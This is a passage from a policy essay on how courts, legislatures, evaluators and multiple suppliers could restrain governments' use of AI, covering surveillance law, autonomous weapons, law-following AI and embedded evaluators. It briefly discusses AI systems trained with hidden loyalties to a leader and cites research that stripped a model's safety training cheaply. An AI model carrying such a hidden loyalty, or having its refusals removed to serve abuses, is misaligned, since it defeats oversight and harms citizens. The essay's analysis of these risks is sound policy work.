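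AI makes this gap more serious. Suppose a broker sells the locations of one million phones, recorded every 15 minutes, which comes to 96 million records a day. An agency with a few hundred analysts could follow some suspects, but software could identify every phone that was at a Saturday protest and where each one was that night. An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders would have no reason to refuse an order to run this search, because no court has clearly ruled it illegal.

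In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted to close the gap by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 219 to 199. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Biden administration opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed a similar law for its own officials in 2025. Like Sanders's bill, any such proposal still pending in Congress will lapse in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce it under the new majorities.

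Intelligence agencies adopted their own rules for sensitive purchased data in 2024. These rules may prevent careless use, but an administration that wanted to watch its opponents could rewrite them without anyone else's approval.

### Foreign surveillance that collects Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. It had about 292,000 targets in 2024. When targets write to Americans, the government collects those messages too, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name.

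A special court approves the programme's rules each year, mostly in secret and usually after hearing only from the government. In April 2022 the court described how FBI staff had broken the rules by searching for information about people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public did not learn of this until May 2023.

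Outside pressure did have an effect. After the FBI tightened its procedures, its searches for Americans fell from almost three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Congress wrote some of the new procedures into law in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years. But an amendment that would have required a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House, 212 to 212.

These limits were also written for human searchers. A rule that an FBI agent must give a reason for typing in an American's name does not clearly apply to a model that reads the whole collection and reports what seems suspicious. Congress could require a warrant for that as well, but it would first have to decide what counts as a search.

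### Rules on autonomous weapons

No American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

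A future secretary could also change the directive. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days, which gives legislators a chance to object but does not let them block it. The laws of war still apply, so a commander may not deliberately attack civilians with any weapon. But those laws mainly protect people from an enemy's army and were not designed to stop a president from using an automated army to stay in office.

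An international ban on autonomous weapons seems far away. Governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, under rules that let any participating country block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted for more talks by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

### The European Union's bans and their exception

The EU's AI Act directly limits governments as well as companies. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that score people on their general behaviour when the score leads to bad treatment in unrelated matters. It also bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their personality or profile, and to build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

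Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they do not get it.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. EU members insisted on this exception because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the American dispute could not take the same form in Europe. But the Act would not have forbidden either of the uses that Anthropic refused if an army or a spy agency wanted them. A police force that used the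 same system for ordinary policing would have to follow the Act, so the protection depends partly on how a government describes its purpose.

Hungary showed that the ban could be weak even against the police. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke Article 5, but the ban covers only live identification, and it was unclear whether comparing photographs afterwards would count as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June. The police later announced that they would not punish the marchers, who were probably protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

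Human rights law does not completely exempt national security, and European judges have ruled against governments on that basis. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of messages lacked proper safeguards. Campaigners had brought the case in 2013, and Britain had replaced the surveillance law by the time they won.

### Speed and secrecy

Courts and legislatures can act quickly when they know what the executive is doing. The table compares four American cases.

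| What the executive did | Public from the start? | What limited it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders against Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Lin's temporary injunction | Four weeks |
| Total Information Awareness, 2002 | Mostly | Congress ended its funding | Under two years |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records, 2001 | No | An appeals court and then Congress | Nearly 14 years |
| Warrantless searches for one man's messages, about 2011 | No | A district court found them unconstitutional | About 13 years |

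Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching records of everyday activities such as travel and purchases. Newspapers wrote about it in late 2002, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. But some of the research continued in secret at the NSA. Today's AI could do much of what the project's designers only hoped for.

Secrecy also makes it harder to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was watching them. Edward Snowden began leaking documents a few months later. Without his leaks, the bulk collection of phone records might have continued for many more years, since judges on the secret court had repeatedly approved it.

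War also makes courts slower or more cautious. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while it considered Anthropic's case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Officials needed reliable systems, but a government can stay at war for years, and a leader may find it easiest to expand surveillance during a wartime emergency.

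### What judges and legislators understand

The two courts reacted differently to technology they could not fully understand. Lin compared the government's claims with detailed evidence about how Claude works and found the claims mistaken. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas called the model unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges treated the uncertainty as a reason to trust the defence secretary's judgment.

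The majority's approach makes sense if officials understand the technology better than judges do. But Michael's memo contained basic errors, and the Pentagon was willing to use equally unpredictable models from other companies. If courts always resolve uncertainty in the executive's favour, they will have less control over systems that are harder to understand.

In 2020, a Dutch court took the opposite approach and stopped SyRI, a government system that combined records on employment, debts and benefits to identify possible fraud. The court ruled against the government partly because it would not disclose how the system worked, so the judges did not need to understand the software themselves. Requiring such explanations would be hard with secret military systems, but judges could at least demand them in closed court.

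Congress has little technical expertise of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff now rely heavily on agencies and companies for technical advice. But its strongest power, refusing to pay for a use of AI it dislikes, does not require much expertise. The annual defence bill is a good place for such a restriction, since presidents are reluctant to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. An override takes two-thirds of both houses, however, which the new Democratic majorities will not have without Republican votes.

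### Whether the executive obeys

Courts cannot enforce their own rulings. In the United States, the marshals who carry out federal judges' orders work for the Justice Department, and so for the president. After Lin's first injunction, the administration reportedly let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. But the administration gave up little by obeying, because it could still move to other suppliers.

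The same administration was slower to comply when an order conflicted with a policy it cared more about. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told it to "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador. The administration brought him back about eight weeks later to face criminal charges.

The *Democracy Report 2026* from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, which combines the judgments of thousands of experts, finds that about 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies. For the first time in more than 50 years, it does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem still considers American elections genuine, but it lowered the country's rating largely because Congress and other institutions were doing less to restrain the president. Those institutions would also have to limit the state's use of AI.

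Expert ratings can exaggerate a decline in democracy. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that measures which need little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed hardly any global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. Their data end before 2025 and so do not contradict V-Dem's latest rating of the United States. But the president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, so American voters can still limit him.

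South Korea's institutions stopped an executive even faster. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to parliament. Citizens gathered outside to block the soldiers, and some legislators climbed fences to get in. Within three hours, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Parliament impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and voters elected an opposition politician to replace him in June.

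A commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to have the legislators dragged out. He did not pass the order on. The Constitutional Court concluded that parliament was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed the president would probably have cleared the chamber before the vote.

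## Ways to divide control of AI among companies, governments and citizens

Using machines to clear South Korea's parliament would have been dangerous because only the president could have called them off. Several proposals try to ensure that someone other than the official or company giving the order can always stop such machines.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out the principle behind such proposals in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. If the state is too weak, people live at the mercy of armed groups or under the rigid customs of their community, and if society is too weak, they live under a despot. The corridor between these conditions is narrow because the state and society must both keep getting stronger, or one will dominate the other. In Athens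 around 500 BC, for example, reforms that built a more capable government also let citizens vote to exile a politician for ten years.

On this view, only a strong government can restrain the AI companies, but it shouldn't have powerful AI unless legislators, judges and citizens have something comparable. However, Acemoglu and Robinson judge a society's strength largely by its results, so their book offers no way to calculate how much AI a parliament needs.

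A 1972 incident makes the proposals easier to compare. President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, wanted the US tax agency to investigate hundreds of people who worked for or supported Nixon's election opponent, and gave a list of them to the agency's head, Johnnie Walters. Walters asked the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. Since 1998 it has been a crime for a president to ask any "officer or employee" of the agency to audit a particular taxpayer.

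If AI agents did the agency's work and a president ordered them to audit his opponent's 1,000 largest donors, no official would be left to lock the list in a safe instead of acting on it. The 1998 law might not apply either, because an AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee.

| Design | Who could stop the order | Who could remove that protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that refuse illegal orders | The AI, as its developer trained it | The developer, or an agency that buys another model | Slower automation and wrongful refusals |
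| Access for legislators and auditors, and several suppliers | A second supplier's system, or Congress later | Congress, or a president who ignores it | Duplicate systems and more chances of misuse |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Nobody directly | The company | Possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Open models, and computing power in several democracies | Nobody directly | Nobody, once a model is public; host governments can cut off computing power | Misuse by criminals and hostile states |

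### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

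Officials obey the law partly because they fear prison and lawsuits, which would not frighten an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the relevant civil rights law applies only to a "person", the medical staff believed the note was real, and the state may be immune.

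Much then depends on who decides what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several possibilities:

- The AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law. It might reach a conclusion that no judge would accept, and act on it thousands of times.
- It could predict how a court would rule. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore the chance of a pardon, which would save the president from punishment without making his order legal.
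- It could follow the president's interpretation, which normally binds the executive branch.
- A panel of federal judges, picked at random from around the country, could settle disputes. No single judge could then redirect every AI agent in the government.

If the president's lawyers wrote that the Constitution lets him direct any audit, an agent that followed his interpretation would start auditing the donors, while one that predicted court rulings would probably refuse. A president might instead order audits of everyone who claimed a certain deduction, knowing that most of them supported his opponent. An AI agent could not easily tell this order from an honest one.

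The main objection to law-following AI is that it moves power from officials to whoever trains it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a related worry among scholars that somebody has to choose whether the AI follows a law's exact words or its purpose, and that the AI then applies that choice automatically everywhere. Some of the scholars also feared that giving AI its own legal duties would distract attention from its developers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, beside people, states and companies, though it does not claim that AI is a person. This may describe AI's influence well, but a company might use the idea to shift blame onto its own product.

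Supporters answer that limits written by elected legislators, such as the 1998 tax law, are more legitimate than limits based on a company's own ethics, such as the terms Anthropic wrote and defended against the Pentagon. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, also want proof that an AI agent obeys the law, even when told to break it, before it receives any government power. For this to work, the tester would have to be independent of both the developer and the president. Congress would probably have to require all this, since the D.C. Circuit has let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose model refuses some tasks.

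O'Keefe and colleagues think the most serious objection may be that strict tests could slow down the government's use of AI. In a war, a weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could get soldiers killed. But O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that banning AI agents from government would be better, since officials may need trustworthy AI to check what companies' AI is doing.

### Access for legislators and auditors, and several suppliers

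Davidson and colleagues want people outside the executive to have AI as good as the president's. How widely they would share an AI system depends on what it can do. They would let nearly everyone use AI that is good at strategy, but would give the best hacking AI first to people who protect important computer systems. They would restrict access to AI that designs weapons and have several government bodies oversee it.

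In the tax example, congressional staff with such AI could check every new audit overnight and see how many were of the opposition's donors. The staff could not stop the audits, but Congress could hold hearings or withhold money. This works only if the staff can see the agency's records and cannot be dismissed by the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for abuses inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued. He could not have dismissed the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, because only Congress can remove that official.

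Buying AI from several suppliers would protect the government if one of them had built a hidden loyalty into its system. Suppose two AI systems must both approve every audit, and each would approve an unlawful one 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it only 1 per cent of the time. If both suppliers build on the same underlying model, the figure may stay close to 10 per cent, so Davidson and colleagues want the models to come from different developers. Requiring two approvals also blocks more lawful audits. If each system wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, together they reject almost 4 per cent, or about 20,000 in every 500,000.

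Having several AI suppliers restrains officials only if all the suppliers' systems must agree to a task. If one system's agreement is enough, officials can choose the supplier that refuses least, as the Pentagon did when it turned to Anthropic's rivals. Having several suppliers protects a government if one is disloyal, but it can also make it easier for officials to ignore a supplier that refuses on principle.

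For armies, Davidson and colleagues suggest that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of weapons would pass through human officers or need several people's approval, and people could switch the weapons off remotely. More tentatively, they suggest banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would have protected the legislators in Seoul.

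They accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they think many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy opportunity. This is plausible for a company executive who stumbles on a chance to plant a hidden loyalty, but less reassuring about a president who has spent years dismissing the people who could stop him.

Wider access also makes misuse more likely. If each user has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking or misusing a dangerous system in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 2 per cent with 20 users and 39 per cent with 500. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share the most dangerous systems only with trusted groups and have several others monitor that use. Going from one user to 20 probably does the most to prevent a coup, and it adds fairly little risk of misuse.

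### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

The companies were slower to give up control over publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

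Ten days later Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff, with a few exceptions such as customer data and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can black out passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks these cuts are excessive.

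A separate METR project, which began before the pledge, shows how much such cuts can matter. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have helped other developers speed up too. The public still learned something Anthropic might not have disclosed on its own, but it has to trust METR's reading of evidence it cannot see.

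OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised.

None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release, and the companies can end the arrangements. Evaluators may also be lenient with a company that pays them. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred accountants from selling most consulting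 services to the public companies they audit.

Employees who talk to evaluators may also risk losing their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

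Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, but even they have not always been tough. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

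Even a fearless evaluator may miss the problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test. In the tax example, evaluators might discover that a company had trained its agents to put the president above the law, but they would not see an order he later gave inside the tax agency.

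According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei also made a stronger proposal in June 2026, which would make outside testing mandatory and let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models. But a president who could dismiss the agency's head might use its veto against companies that displeased him.

### Open models and computing power in several democracies

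Once a developer has published an open model, neither the developer nor a government can take back every copy. This makes open models the hardest of these protections to remove, but it also means nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to help people make biological weapons. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from Llama 2, a model Meta had published, for less than $200.

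Open models can also undermine law-following AI, because an official could download one, remove its refusals and use it against the donors. The donors could use the same model to prepare 1,000 legal challenges, even if the government had pressed every AI company to refuse them service. But they would need computers to run it, and a government can cut off computing power more easily than it can delete every copy of a model.

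One reason to have computing power in several democracies is that a donor whom American companies had refused could rent computers in Canada or France. Davidson and colleagues suggest supporting advanced AI development and chip supply chains in several countries, although duplicating data centres would be expensive.

They also suggest that allies could share decisions formally, as the United States and Britain did in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Each promised not to use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan, so nobody learned whether the United States would have accepted a refusal. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it badly needed American aid. An ally's veto over AI would be similarly weak if the ally depended on American models or chips.

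Some allies have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands could seriously disrupt American AI development. But so far the Dutch government has mostly used this power in line with American policy, by restricting sales to China.

### The case for some concentration

Dividing control among more developers can make other dangers worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams can increase the risk of disaster. The risk also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, which is a problem for Davidson and colleagues' proposal that developers disclose what their AI can do.

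Having fewer AI developers may also slow the spread of weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and few people would feel safer if many more did. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single AI project might better protect its models from theft.

But they worry that outsiders would struggle to check a single project's work. Developers with similar abilities can use their AI to monitor one another's. If one project were far ahead, nobody else would know enough to search its systems for hidden loyalties, and any AI the project used for the search might be disloyal too. If a government did create a single project, they would want legislators, courts and preferably allies to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models.

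The argument about racing concerns how many groups build AI, which is a separate question from how many people must agree before anyone uses it. A country could have one laboratory and still require consent from both main parties, a court and an ally before the government used the most dangerous systems. But every additional veto blocks some harmless uses. If five bodies must consent and each independently refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests, about 41 per cent of those requests will fail. A government might accept that failure rate for requests to send armed robots into a city, but not for requests to pay tax refunds.
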